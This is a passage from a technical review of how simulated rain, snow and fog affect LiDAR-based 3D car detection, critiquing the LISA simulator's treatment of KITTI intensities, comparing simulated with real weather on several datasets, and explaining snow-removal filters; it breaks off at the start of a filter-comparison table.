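At severity level 3, Li and colleagues set the fog's extinction coefficient to 0.02 per metre, slightly more than the 0.018 of rain at 500 mm/h (calculated for this reference). Yet the fog lowers accuracy on cars by 1.2 points, while the rain lowers it by 27.1. The fog program, as printed, never deletes LiDAR points, so dimming alone seems to do little harm. Kilic and colleagues also concluded that missing LiDAR points contribute most to missed detections, though they attributed the missing points to the rain.

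Detectors tolerate randomly missing points well. In Li and colleagues' tests, randomly deleting a third of the scan lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points. The zeros could do more harm because they are probably not spread at random. Dark paint, or a panel at a steep angle to the beam, could give zeros over most of a car, so that some cars lose almost all their points and others very few.

### Does this explain the flat curve?

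It explains why the loss is already so high at 5 mm/h, but only partly why it stays the same up to 500 mm/h.

The first severity level already removes the points with zero intensity, so heavier rain has little further effect on them. By LISA's formulas, a beam aimed at a surface with zero intensity gains a false point from a raindrop in about 2% of cases at 5 mm/h and in more than 20% at 500 mm/h (calculated for this reference), but the car loses its real point whether or not a false one appears.

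Li and colleagues' other explanation for the flat curve is that the false points are too sparse to affect detection. This is plausible in light rain but less so at 500 mm/h, when there are roughly ten times as many false points.

The remaining points are harder to explain. As rain increases from 5 to 500 mm/h, the lowest intensity that passes the limit rises from 0.06 to 0.16 at 30 m, and from 0.17 to 0.93 at 50 m. The printed algorithm should therefore delete many more points on distant cars, and AP should fall further. It might not fall if the cars that detectors still find at 5 mm/h are mostly close to the sensor, where the limit stays low, or if their remaining points are very bright. Alternatively, the program Li and colleagues ran may differ from the printed algorithm. Counting car points by distance and intensity would show whether the first two explanations are possible.

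### Other explanations for the difference from nuScenes

Dong and colleagues suggest that nuScenes detectors cope with simulated weather because their training data includes real rain. This may well help, but it doesn't explain why the losses on KITTI don't depend on the rain rate. It also fits poorly with the results on Waymo, which also contains rainy scans but where PointPillars' score falls from 59.13 to 34.85 in the same simulated rain.

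The metrics also differ, as nuScenes is more lenient about a box's position and averages over ten classes. PointPillars' mean AP on nuScenes is 27.69 on clean scans and 27.71 in rain, so the other errors included in NDS are not hiding a fall in detection accuracy.

The nuScenes metric is sensitive to missing points. When Dong and colleagues cut holes in the objects, PointPillars lost 35% of its mean AP on nuScenes and 21% of its AP on moderately difficult KITTI cars (calculated for this reference). If simulated rain had removed most of the points on nuScenes cars, the score would almost certainly have dropped.

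Merging scans could reduce the effect of simulated rain on nuScenes. The nuScenes example that Dong and colleagues published with their code combines the current scan with nine earlier ones before applying the corruption. If 59% of the points on a car disappeared, ten merged scans would still have about four times as many points on it as a single complete scan (calculated for this reference). However, a door that returns zero intensity in one scan will probably do so in the others, so merging would not fill that gap.

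A difference in intensity scales would have a much larger effect. KITTI stores intensity as a fraction between 0 and 1, and nuScenes as a number from 0 to 255. LISA's limit in dry air never exceeds 0.9 within the sensor's maximum range. If LISA receives the nuScenes numbers unchanged, any point with a value of 1 or more passes at every distance. The echo LISA calculates for the point is also up to 255 times too strong, so a raindrop's echo is rarely stronger. The simulated rain would then leave nearly all the points in place.

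The published instructions do not show whether this happened. They pass the array of points directly to a function called rain_sim without specifying the scale of the intensities, so any conversion would have to take place inside the function. Simulated rain lowered CenterPoint's mean AP on nuScenes from 59.28 to 56.08, but a drop could occur even with unconverted intensities, because LISA would delete any points with an intensity of zero and slightly dim the rest.

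The snow results suggest that the nuScenes losses would be small even with the right scale. Dong and colleagues simulated snow on nuScenes with Hahner and colleagues' model, which has no detection limit for falling snow. PointPillars scored 27.57 in that snow and CenterPoint 55.90, both within 0.2 points of their rain scores. The physics also points to small losses, since even the heaviest rain in the test weakens echoes only slightly. The KITTI result is therefore probably the misleading one, whether or not the nuScenes rain was too weak.

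*Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption from Fusion Strategy* (2024) still uses these settings, simulating rain on KITTI with LISA at 0.2 mm/h for its low level and 7.3 mm/h for its high level. If most of the accuracy loss appears even when the simulator is set to no rain, these two levels are nearly the same test. A detector could then improve its rain score just by getting better at detecting cars that have lost their darkest points.

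### Checks that would expose the fault

The most direct check is to run the simulator with no rain and compare the result with the original scan. The two should match apart from a little range noise. But if LISA works as printed, more than half of the points on KITTI's cars will be missing, and the detector will lose most of the 26 points of AP even without rain.

The rain rate should be tiny, such as 0.001 mm/h, rather than zero. The Marshall-Palmer formula is undefined at zero, so a program may handle that case separately and return the scan unchanged, which would hide the fault.

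A second run at 0.2 mm/h would catch an incomplete repair. If a programmer raises each failing intensity only to the minimum that passes in dry air, the first check succeeds, but any drizzle pushes those points back below the limit. Rain of 0.2 mm/h weakens the echo from an object at 50 m by only about 1% (calculated for this reference), so it should remove very few points.

Counting the deleted points by class, distance and stored intensity would also help identify the cause. Real attenuation would mainly remove weak returns from far away. If many of the deleted points are on nearby cars and have an intensity of zero, the stored intensity values are the cause.

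To measure how much this lowers AP, a tester could run LISA with the reflectivity of every KITTI surface set to 0.9, then give the surviving points their original intensities, dimmed by the rain. At 5 mm/h, points up to about 108 m away would then pass the detection limit (calculated for this reference). If the loss on cars almost disappears, the stored intensities caused it.

The corresponding check for nuScenes is to run the simulation on single scans, once with the original intensities and once with them divided by 255. A much larger loss in the second run would show that the intensity scale matters.

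Counting the changed points is useful even when a detector seems to do well. Dong and colleagues' published example for KITTI catches any error during the corruption step and continues with the scan it has. A corruption that fails to run could therefore look like one that doesn't reduce the detector's accuracy.

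## How closely does simulated weather match real weather?

Researchers judge simulated weather by whether the altered scans look like real ones and whether detectors lose as much accuracy as they do in real weather. Simulated snow and fog have passed a fairly easy test of resemblance, but the accuracy losses match less well. On Waymo, LISA's simulated rain lowers AP more than real rain does, and simulated snow on KITTI causes several times the loss that real snow causes on other datasets. Real snow also settles on cars, which seems to make them easier to detect, and the common simulators leave this out.

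### Can a classifier recognise simulated snow and fog?

Li and colleagues trained two neural networks to tell clear scans from bad-weather ones, one using real snow from the Boreas dataset and the other using real fog from the STF dataset. Both used PointNet, an architecture that summarises a whole point cloud at once. They then used the networks to classify 14,962 KITTI scans, half of them clean and half with simulated weather.

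| Classifier | Size of training set | Accuracy on other real scans | Accuracy on KITTI scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 24,292 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Fog | 1,787 | 80.0% | 92.6% |

The classifiers recognised at least 94% of the simulated snow scans and at least 85% of the simulated fog scans, even if all their mistakes were on simulated scans (calculated for this reference).

This test is easy to pass because the classifier has only two possible outputs. A cluster of stray points around the sensor may be enough to get the label "snow", and snow ten times too dense would probably pass as easily as realistic snow.

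The fog result hints at such a problem. The classifier did better on simulated fog than on the real fog it was meant to recognize. It was tested on only about 200 real scans, but chance alone would rarely shift its 80.0% score by more than 6 points (calculated for this reference). Li and colleagues blame the small training set, but that doesn't explain why the same network did well on KITTI. Simulated fog may be easier to tell from clear weather, especially since STF includes light fog that barely changes a scan.

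A harder test would be whether a network can tell real snow from simulated snow. If it did no better than guessing, the simulation would be very good. But Boreas has a 128-beam LiDAR and KITTI a 64-beam one, so a network comparing real Boreas snow with simulated KITTI snow could succeed using only the difference between the sensors. Adding simulated snow to clear Boreas scans would remove that difference.

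Li and colleagues also compared real, simulated and clean scans using the features that the classifiers had learned. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two sets of data have the same distribution. It was 0.055 between real and simulated snow, and 0.145 between real snow and clean scans. For fog, the figures were 0.030 and 0.130.

These distances add little to the accuracy figures. They were measured on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, a method for flattening data with many dimensions. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it distorts the gaps between groups, so a small gap on the map need not mean a small gap in the original features. The features also come from networks trained only to separate clear weather from bad. Such a network tends to discard other differences between scans, so those it labels "snow" will land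 near each other largely because of how it was trained.

Li and colleagues compared real and simulated rain by eye, because rain's effects on real scans were too subtle for a classifier to detect. In Boreas scans from the same place, both showed a few false points near the sensor and gaps on the road. Since real rain has such subtle effects, the 26-point AP loss in simulated rain on KITTI looks suspiciously large. This fits the explanation that KITTI's zero intensities cause most of the loss.

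### Real and simulated rain on Waymo

Kilic and colleagues compared how much real and simulated rain degrade detection. They trained three detectors on clear Waymo scans and tested them on clear scans, real rainy scans, and clear scans with three kinds of simulated rain. The table gives average precision (AP) for vehicles at Waymo's Level 1, which covers the easier objects.

| Test scans | SECOND | Part-A² | PV-RCNN |
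|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 58.4 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Rain from Bijelic and colleagues' fog model | 50.8 | 58.8 | 57.4 |
| Real rain | 40.0 | 48.5 | 42.2 |
| Rain from LISA | 28.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Rain from Goodin and colleagues' model | 10.6 | 11.9 | 11.7 |

LISA's simulated rain lowers AP 1.3 to 2.1 times as much as real rain does, Goodin and colleagues' rain 2.4 to 3.3 times as much, and the adapted fog model only 30% to 41% as much. LISA overstates the loss by 11.5 AP points on average and the fog model understates it by 12.1 (calculated for this reference), so the table does not show that LISA is more realistic than the fog model. Kilic and colleagues base their claim that it is on physical arguments. They say that a rigorous comparison would need scans of the same objects in the same positions with and without real rain, and that no public dataset offered this in 2021.

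LISA might have resembled real rain more closely if its simulated rain had been lighter. Its rain rates averaged about 20 mm/h and had not been matched to the rain in the Waymo recordings.

LISA also changes which detector scores highest. Part-A² does best in clear weather and in real rain, but PV-RCNN does best in LISA's simulated rain. The fog model ranks the detectors in the same order as real rain, though perhaps only because it changes their clear-weather scores so little.

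The rainy Waymo scenes differ from the clear ones in more than the weather. Waymo's Level 2 adds harder objects, including those with five LiDAR points or fewer. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 lowers SECOND's score by 6.8 points in clear weather but by only 0.6 in real rain, so the rainy scenes seem to contain very few labelled objects of this kind. The streets may have been different, or rain may have hidden distant cars so well that annotators never labelled them. If rain hid the cars, it harms detection more than the scores suggest.

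The choice of level affects which simulator looks better. At Level 2, real rain lowers the three detectors' scores by 12.1, 7.8 and 13.8 points, and the fog model comes closer to these drops than LISA does for all three.

### Real and simulated rain on nuScenes

Dong and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023, using the rain labels in nuScenes. The table gives mean AP over ten object classes. The last three detectors combine LiDAR with cameras.

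| Detector | All scans, clean | All scans, simulated rain | Sunny scans | Real rainy scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 27.7 | 27.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| CenterPoint | 59.3 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FUTR3D | 64.2 | 58.4 | 63.7 | 65.7 |
| TransFusion | 66.4 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 66.6 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 68.7 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the results in real and simulated rain are largely consistent, except for detectors that use only cameras. The two LiDAR-only detectors show small losses in both. However, the fusion detectors do slightly better on real rainy scans than on sunny ones, but worse in simulated rain, probably partly because the simulation darkens the camera images and adds a grey layer. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, scores 44.0 in real rain and 25.0 in simulated rain.

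CenterPoint scores about 3 points higher on the full set than on the sunny part, and about 5 points higher than on the rainy part. The full set is made up of those two parts, so its score would normally fall between theirs. The scores may not all come from the same procedure.

Real rain lowers the LiDAR-only detectors' scores far less on nuScenes than on Waymo. One likely reason is that the nuScenes detectors were trained on scans that included rain, while those that Kilic and colleagues tested on Waymo were not. The nuScenes metric also allows larger errors in a box's position.

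Scores from different recordings can differ for reasons other than the weather. In the same results, CenterPoint scores 56.7 by day and 31.0 at night, although a LiDAR supplies its own light and should work at least as well in the dark. The night recordings must differ in other ways, perhaps because some object classes hardly appear in them. If such differences can move the score by 26 points, a 2-point gap between sunny and rainy scans is very weak evidence of how rain affects detection.

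### Real snow costs less than simulated snow on KITTI

STF, the dataset from northern Europe, has enough labelled snow for a comparison. Hahner and colleagues sorted its 3,916 snowy test scans by how many points a snow filter would remove from a space 10 m long, 2 m wide and 2 m high in front of the car. They classed scans with 10 to 79 such points as light snowfall and scans with 80 or more as heavy. The table shows how well detectors trained only on clear scans detected moderately difficult cars, averaged over three training runs.

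| Detector | Clear | Light snowfall | Heavy snowfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 45.4 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 45.2 | 41.3 | 39.5 |
| CenterPoint | 44.1 | 40.9 | 38.7 |
| Part-A² | 42.8 | 38.0 | 36.6 |
| SECOND | 42.1 | 37.8 | 36.1 |
| PointRCNN | 41.8 | 39.0 | 36.7 |
| PointPillars | 38.2 | 34.1 | 30.9 |

On average, AP is 3.9 points lower in light real snowfall than in clear weather and 5.9 points lower in heavy snowfall. PV-RCNN's score is an eighth lower in heavy snowfall than in clear weather, but it drops by half in the simulated snow that Li and colleagues added to KITTI. Even their lightest snow, at 0.5 mm/h, lowers the average detector's score by almost a third (calculated for this reference).

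A second dataset supports the smaller figure. On Tang and colleagues' paired Canadian drives, snow lowered the detector's score by about 9 points, again about an eighth of its clear-weather score (calculated for this reference).

KITTI's zero intensities explain part of the excess, because LISA also produced the KITTI snow. The snowfall rates explain more of it, since the top three severity levels exceed the usual limit for natural snowfall.

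The snow model of Hahner and colleagues may err in the other direction, by harming detection less than real snow does. When Dong and colleagues applied it to nuScenes, CenterPoint lost about 6% of its mean AP, compared with 12% in heavy real snowfall on STF (calculated for this reference). The datasets and metrics differ, so the comparison is only a hint. A better check would be to add the simulated snow to STF's clear scans and see whether AP falls by 6 points, as it does in the real snow. In their own paper, Hahner and colleagues used the simulated snow to train detectors, not to test them.

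Real snowfall lowers detection scores more at longer distances. Averaged over the seven detectors, heavy snowfall reduces the score for cars by 11% within 30 m, 19% between 30 and 50 m, and 28% beyond 50 m, relative to clear weather (calculated for this reference). Attenuation and blocked beams would both produce this pattern.

The snowy and clear scans show different streets and traffic, so some of the gap may not be due to snow. STF's snowfall is also fairly mild. Tang and colleagues describe it as lighter than the snowfall in CADC and WADS, so the gap could exceed an eighth in a blizzard.

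### Why did detectors do better in heavier snow?

Yang and Bos (2026) found that AP rose with snowfall on two datasets, CADC and WADS-3D. WADS-3D is their version of WADS with boxes around the cars. They made its 4,100 frames by rotating 2,050 full-circle scans to face forwards. They studied only cars because other road users were too rare in the snowy scenes.

Snowfall was measured by applying two filters in turn. The first picks out isolated points, and the second picks out points with the low intensity typical of snowflakes. The frames were then sorted by number of snow points into groups that each contained about the same number of cars.

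| | WADS-3D | CADC |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 64 beams | 32 beams |
| Snow points per frame | 764 to 19,386 | 142 to 4,447 |
| Training of the detectors | clear KITTI scans | further training on half of CADC, with snow points removed |
| Change in AP after filtering out the snow | +6.7 points | almost none |
| Correlation of snowfall with points per car | 0.82 | 0.73 |

AP rose more evenly on WADS-3D than on CADC as snowfall increased, and filtering out the snow did not remove the trend on either dataset. Something else in the snowier frames must therefore more than offset the harm from falling snow.

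The extra AP came almost entirely from finding more cars. False alarms showed no clear trend. Yang and Bos therefore trained a second model to predict whether a detector would find a car, based on properties of the car and the scene. They then estimated how much each property contributed to the prediction. On WADS-3D, the number of points on the car and its distance together accounted for 40% to 50%, and snowfall for less than 3%. On CADC, the number of points alone accounted for about 55% and the car's average intensity for 18%.

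In WADS-3D, the cars in snowier frames were not significantly closer to the sensor, so distance does not explain the extra points. In CADC, cars in snowier frames also returned stronger echoes, with a correlation of 0.69 between snowfall and average intensity.

The correlations are imprecise. The published p-values are consistent with 10 groups of frames for WADS-3D and 15 for CADC, so each correlation compares group averages rather than individual cars. With so few groups, the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.96 for WADS-3D and from 0.35 to 0.91 for CADC (ranges calculated for this report).

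The snowfall groups are also not independent. According to Tang and colleagues, CADC's snowy drives took place on only three days, so frames with similar snowfall often come from the same day and streets. One day with heavy snow and many large, unobstructed cars could produce much of the trend.

### Snow lying on cars

Yang and Bos propose three explanations for the better detection. Snow on bushes and verges may smooth the background, so cars stand out more. Snowflakes very close to a car may count as points on its surface, because the sensor can't separate two objects only a few centimetres apart. A matt layer of snow on the car may return light that shiny paint would reflect away.

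The smooth background is the least supported explanation, because it should mainly reduce false alarms, and those did not clearly fall. The second explanation is harder to rule out. Filtering did not remove the trend, but a filter that looks for isolated points would probably miss snowflakes right next to a car.

The change from shiny to matt fits best, because it would produce both more points and the stronger echoes seen on CADC. Yang and Bos cite their own controlled study as further support. They scanned clean and snow-covered vehicles with LiDARs of four wavelengths and resolutions. The snow made the vehicles bulkier, which added points, and strengthened the echoes, especially at slanting angles and long range.

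The extra bulk of snow on a car probably can't add many points by itself. The rows of the WADS sensor are about 27 cm apart at a distance of 30 m, so a car 1.5 m tall spans five or six of them. A 10 cm layer of snow on the roof would raise that number by only 7% on average (calculated for this reference). Snow could add far more points by returning beams that clean paint would reflect away from the sensor.

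Indirect evidence is consistent with snow on the cars in WADS-3D. They have more points on average than the cars in KITTI, even though they are farther away and the sensor's rows are wider apart. Their boxes are taller than KITTI's but smaller in length and width. The two sensors use different intensity scales, so the WADS-3D cars' lower average intensity doesn't rule out bright snow.

Labelling could also contribute to the trend. If dense snowfall hides a distant car completely, an annotator may not draw a box around it, which leaves cars with plenty of points in the labels. Average points per car would then rise with snowfall even if every car were clean. Comparing the same parked cars before and after a snowfall would avoid this problem.

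Lying snow can help a detector find cars, but not in simulated snow, where the cars stay clean. Yang and Bos could not test in their study whether lying snow also helps with smaller targets such as pedestrians, but they plan to.

### How the clear and snowy drives compare

Other studies have found that real snow lowers accuracy. One of them, *Understanding LiDAR Performance for Autonomous Vehicles Under Snowfall Conditions* (C. Sun, P. Sun and colleagues, 2024), found vehicle detection up to 50% lower in heavy snow. Yang and Bos object that the study pooled four datasets from different LiDARs, so some of the drop may come from differences between the sensors.

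The paired drives of Tang and colleagues avoid this objection because the same car recorded both halves. They gave preference to pairs driven in the same direction and lane. The two halves have similar content, with 89,800 labelled cars and 16,100 pedestrians in the snowy half and 82,200 cars and 17,100 pedestrians in the clear half. Human annotators labelled every frame of the clear validation drives but only every tenth frame of the clear training drives, and a detector labelled the rest. A trial on CADC suggested that this does not reduce accuracy, since a detector trained this way scored 70.8 AP, compared with 70.2 for one trained on complete human labels.

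The loss of 9 points on these pairs doesn't contradict the rise that Yang and Bos found. Even the mildest frames in their study contained some falling snow, about 0.7% of all LiDAR points, so they had no clear-weather baseline. AP could drop when snow begins to fall and recover somewhat as it builds up on the cars. Their CADC detectors had also trained on other CADC frames, where they could learn to recognize snow-covered cars, while the detector in the paired test had trained on clear drives.

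Scores show no such recovery on STF, where all seven detectors scored lower in heavy snowfall than in light, by 2.0 points on average (calculated for this reference). Moving cars may carry less snow than parked ones, and the small space in which Hahner and colleagues counted snow points could contain snow kicked up by the car in front. Whether AP rises or falls with snowfall seems to depend as much on where the snow is as on how much there is.

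The paired drives do not capture every effect of winter, because the clear drives took place in the same season as the snowy ones, some only a day before or after. Snow may therefore have lain on the ground and on parked cars during both drives in a pair. If so, the 9-point difference mostly measures the effect of falling and fresh snow, which makes it a fairer comparison for a simulator that leaves out lying snow.

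Researchers could also use these pairs to test a simulator directly, by adding simulated snow to the clear drives and checking whether the detector loses the same 9 points. Tang and colleagues left simulated snow out of their first experiments because the existing programs did not directly suit their LiDAR and would have needed careful fitting.

### Simulators that learn from real weather

Two April 2026 papers from the same group, *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* and *ReaLiTy and LADS*, combine LISA's geometry with intensities learned from real weather. The first applies this mainly to artificial street scenes, and the second to real clear-weather scans from KITTI and nuScenes.

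The generated intensities match real snow well by the first paper's measures. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between generated and real intensities is 0.27, compared with 10.48 for purely physical intensities. But as with rain, the network's input in this test was already real. The paper also reports a mean squared error of 0.0010 on a scale from 0 to 1 and describes it as a deviation of 0.10%. Its square root is a typical error of about 3% of the scale (calculated for this reference), which is not small compared with the low intensities of many points.

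A more demanding test is to train a detector only on generated snow and measure how well it detects objects in real snow. It should do well if the generated snow resembles real snow. Both papers train PV-RCNN on 4,000 scans and test it on real snow from CADC.

| Training scans | AP for cars in real snow |
|---|---|
| Artificial scenes, LISA snow, physical intensities | 4.1 |
| Artificial scenes, LISA snow, learned intensities | 6.0 |
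| Clear KITTI scans | 6.8 |
| KITTI scans, LISA snow, learned intensities | 28.4 |
| Real CADC snow | 45.2 and 47.9 |

The learned intensities add only 1.9 points on artificial scenes. A detector trained on real scans without snow does slightly better than one trained on artificial scenes with learned snow, so the realism of the streets and cars seems to matter more here than the weather.

On real KITTI scans, the generated snow closes about half of the gap between training on clear scans and training on real snow (calculated for this reference). Much of this gain could come from matching the sensor rather than from realistic snow. The network learned its intensities from CADC, so it also learned how CADC's LiDAR records brightness, which could help a detector even in clear weather. Testing the detectors on clear scans from the same sensor, such as those from Tang and colleagues' clear drives,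 would separate the two effects.

The results for nuScenes support this suspicion. Its LiDAR has 32 beams, like CADC's, yet a detector trained on clear-weather nuScenes scans scores only 5.9 in CADC snow, slightly less than one trained on KITTI, so the number of beams is not the main obstacle. The main obstacle could be differences in intensity scale, which learned intensities would correct without simulating snow any better. *ReaLiTy and LADS* includes no result for KITTI scans with LISA snow and unchanged intensities, so it is unclear how much of the 28.4 the network contributed.

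The evidence for learned rain is even weaker. *ReaLiTy and LADS* compares its rain with Boreas only by eye. The earlier paper runs a detection test, but on KITTI scans with simulated rain, which it also used to train the network for that test. The detector's score therefore measures how well two simulations agree. The paper justifies this by the lack of a large public dataset with labelled rain, but about a fifth of the labelled frames in nuScenes show rain, and Kilic and colleagues had already tested detectors on real rainy Waymo scans in 2021.

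## Does training on simulated weather, or filtering the points, help?

Training on simulated weather usually raises AP on data recorded in real-world bad weather, but only by a few percentage points. Filters that delete snow points before detection have lowered AP in most tests, though they clearly raised it in one, on very snowy scans from Michigan.

The training results are also indirect evidence of how realistic the simulators are. If simulated rain is realistic, a detector trained on it should do better in real rain. But the detector could also improve because altered scans add variety to the training data, which can help in any weather.

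### Retraining with simulated rain

In 2021, Kilic and colleagues retrained three detectors on Waymo scans with simulated rain and tested them on real rainy scans. The table gives AP for vehicles at Waymo's Level 1.

| Training scans | SECOND | Part-A² | PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40.0 | 48.5 | 42.2 |
| Rain from LISA | 45.7 | 50.8 | 45.0 |
| Rain from Bijelic and colleagues' fog model | 42.1 | 44.0 | 42.7 |
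| Rain from Goodin and colleagues' model | 37.7 | 34.5 | 46.7 |

Only LISA helps all three detectors. It adds 5.7 points for SECOND, 2.3 for Part-A² and 2.8 for PV-RCNN. These gains are 13% to 31% of what each detector loses between clear and rainy scenes (calculated for this reference).

PV-RCNN, however, gains more from Goodin and colleagues' cruder model, 4.5 points, even though that model lowers Part-A²'s score by 14 points. Goodin's rain removes far too many LiDAR points, so PV-RCNN may benefit from training on sparse scans. When the score takes heading into account, PV-RCNN gets 43.3 with Goodin's rain and 43.7 with LISA's, so the detector trained on Goodin's rain finds more vehicles but judges their direction less well.

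Kilic and colleagues conclude that physics-based modelling outperforms existing approaches. The results for SECOND and Part-A² support LISA, but each entry is a single score with no measure of how much it would vary if training were repeated.

### Retraining with simulated snow

Hahner and colleagues ran a larger test in 2022. They trained seven detectors on 3,469 clear STF scans and applied the simulation to every tenth scan, with snowfall rates from 0 to 2.5 mm/h. They then tested the detectors on 1,404 real scans from heavy snowfall. Each score in the table is the AP for moderately difficult cars, averaged over three training runs.

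| Detector | Clear scans only | LISA snow | Hahner's snow | Hahner's snow and wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 39.7 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 39.5 | 39.1 | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| CenterPoint | 38.7 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| PointRCNN | 36.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| Part-A² | 36.6 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 37.5 |
| SECOND | 36.1 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
| PointPillars | 30.9 | 28.7 | 32.9 | 31.4 |

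Training on Hahner's simulated snow raises AP by 1.4 points on average, about a quarter of the gap between clear weather and heavy snowfall. Training on LISA's snow lowers it by 0.5 points (calculated for this reference). STF and KITTI use the same type of LiDAR, so LISA may be deleting dark points from STF's cars, as it seems to do on KITTI. Adding the wet-road model to Hahner's snow helps three detectors and hurts four.

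Hahner and colleagues average three runs to reduce chance variation but do not publish the spread between runs. The table allows a rough estimate. The standard deviation of the seven gains is 0.5 points for Hahner's snow and 0.8 for LISA's (calculated for this reference). These figures include real differences between detectors as well as chance, so chance alone probably shifts a three-run comparison by well under a point.

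By that measure, the average gain from Hahner's snow is real, particularly as all seven detectors improve. SECOND's gain of 0.7 could be luck, and so could most of the differences between the last two columns. Between two single runs, as in the Waymo test, chance differences of about a point would be common. If Waymo results vary about as much as STF results, LISA's 5.7-point gain for SECOND is well above that, but the 1.7-point difference between Goodin's model and LISA on PV-RCNN is not.

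Hahner's snow raises AP by only 0.3 points in clear weather and by 0.3 in light snowfall (calculated for this reference). The extra point in heavy snowfall therefore seems to come from the simulated snow itself rather than from more variety in the training data.

Part-aware augmentation, which divides each training object into parts and applies random changes to them, such as dropping points or adding noise, without imitating any weather, gave similar results. When Li and colleagues trained their eight detectors with it, the mean loss on cars across the 25 simulated corruptions fell only from 11.01 to 10.85 points. The loss from noise on objects fell by about a point, but the loss in simulated snow did not change and the loss in simulated rain rose by 1.1 points.

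### A better score does not prove a better simulator

In 2025, Wu and colleagues compared several simulators with their own learned generator. They trained PointPillars on STF's clear scans and tested it on real snow, fog and rain. For their own generator, they replaced 256 of the 3,469 training scans with generated ones. The table gives AP for distances up to 80 m.

| Training scans | Heavy snow | Dense fog | Rain |
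|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 28.1 | 16.3 | 33.7 |
| LISA | 28.2 | 15.7 | 34.7 |
| Hahner's snow model | 30.0 | 17.4 | not tested |
| Hahner's fog model | 30.0 | 14.6 | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues' generator | 31.0 | 17.7 | 36.0 |

Training gains don't measure realism, because neither the fog model nor the snow model does best in the weather it simulates. The two tie in real snow, and in real fog the snow model improves detection while the fog model makes it worse. Both models put false points near the car, and learning to ignore such points may be useful whatever caused them. But the fog model also weakens distant echoes, which should have given it an advantage in real fog.

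The learned generator does best in all three conditions, but its fine-tuning on real STF weather gives it an advantage here too.

The baseline is also uncertain. PointPillars trained on clear scans scores 28.1 in heavy snow here, but 30.9 in Hahner and colleagues' test. The two papers may have divided the snowy scans differently, but their scores differ by only 0.5 points with LISA and 0.4 with the fog model. If the higher baseline is right, the generator's score of 31.0 is a gain of only 0.1 points.

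### Combining simulated and real weather

Work from 2026 mostly uses simulated weather to supplement real bad-weather scans, not replace them. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (April 2026) trained PV-RCNN on 2,000 labelled scans of real CADC snow plus 2,000 KITTI scans, and tested it on CADC snow. AP for cars was 32.6 when the KITTI scans were clear and 39.5 when they had simulated snow. The gains for pedestrians and trucks, and for the same test with nuScenes scans, were all between 7 and slightly over 8 points.

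Training on 4,000 real snowy scans gave 47.9, so simulated scans were a poor substitute for real ones. The paper describes the two sources as complementary, but showing this would require a comparison with training on the 2,000 real scans alone, which it does not include. If those alone scored above 39.5, the simulated scans would only be lowering the score less than the clear ones do. Part of the gain may also come from matching CADC's sensor.

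Labelled scans of snow are expensive, but *WILD SAM* (2026) needs no labels for its real bad-weather scans. It combines simulated rain and snow with pseudo-labels, which are boxes drawn by a detector, and a denoising step that favours cleaner scans with more reliable boxes. Voxel R-CNN and PV-RCNN++ both improved consistently in tests on real bad-weather scans from the MSU-4S dataset. A weakness of pseudo-labels in heavy weather is that a car the first detector misses is treated as background when the next detector is trained.

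### How a filter picks out snow and rain

A filter processes the scan before it reaches the detector. Most filters rely on snowflakes and raindrops producing isolated points, while a point on a car has neighbours on the same surface.

The simplest version counts the neighbours within a fixed radius and deletes points that have too few. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) instead measures the mean distance d from each point to its k nearest neighbours. It then takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of d over the whole scan, and deletes every point for which

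d > T, with T = μ + s_g σ

where s_g is a factor that the user chooses.

Both versions delete true points on distant objects, because laser beams spread apart with distance. The type of sensor used for KITTI has beams about 0.17° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. On a wall 10 m away, a point has 16 neighbours within 10 cm. On a wall 50 m away, it has none, because the nearest neighbour is 15 cm away (calculated for this reference). The filter therefore treats the whole wall as snow and deletes it.

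Dynamic radius outlier removal (DROR), published in 2018, increases the search radius with range. With a radius of 50 cm at 50 m, the point on the distant wall again has 16 neighbours. But at that distance, a point on the road has only the 6 neighbours on its own ring, and a point on a thin pole has 2, one above and one below (calculated for this reference). A threshold that removes pairs of snowflakes can easily remove the pole as well. DSOR, from 2021, applies the same idea to SOR by making the distance limit depend on range.

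Some filters also use intensity, since flakes and drops usually return weak echoes. DDIOR is one, but its weights must be set by hand for every 10 m of range. In *IDSOR*, Yan and Bengtsson (2026) replace these weights with a curve f(r) that describes how far away the false points tend to be. To get the curve, they ran Teufel and colleagues' weather simulator at many rain and snow rates and fitted a gamma distribution to the ranges of the false points. The curve peaks at 2.7 m (calculated for this reference) and is close to zero beyond 20 m.

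The filter then computes a limit for each point in three steps:

1. It turns the curve into a weight between 0 and 1, α = ρ f(r) / (ρ f(r) + 1), where ρ is a setting for the severity of the weather.
2. It gives the point a dimness score, h = 1 − i, where i is the intensity divided by the highest in the scan.
3. It sets the limit to s · T · (1 − αh), where T is the SOR limit and s a scaling factor, and keeps the point if its mean neighbour distance d is below this.

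Here α is a weight, not the extinction coefficient. With ρ set to 20, a very dim point at 3 m has a limit of 26% of s · T, while a point of half the maximum intensity has 63%. At 20 m, the limits are 98% and 99% (calculated for this reference). The filter therefore removes isolated dim points near the sensor most readily.

Beyond 20 m, the limit is practically the same at every range, so the filter has the same weakness as SOR. The user can choose a large s to protect distant surfaces and rely on the intensity term to catch nearby flakes, but no value of s makes the limit adapt as the gaps between beams widen with distance.

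Yan and Bengtsson tested five filters on falling snow from WADS. In the next table, precision is the share of deleted points that were snow, and recall is the share of snow points that the filter deleted. The last column, calculated for this reference, applies these figures to a scan of 130,000 points, a tenth of them snow.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | True points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
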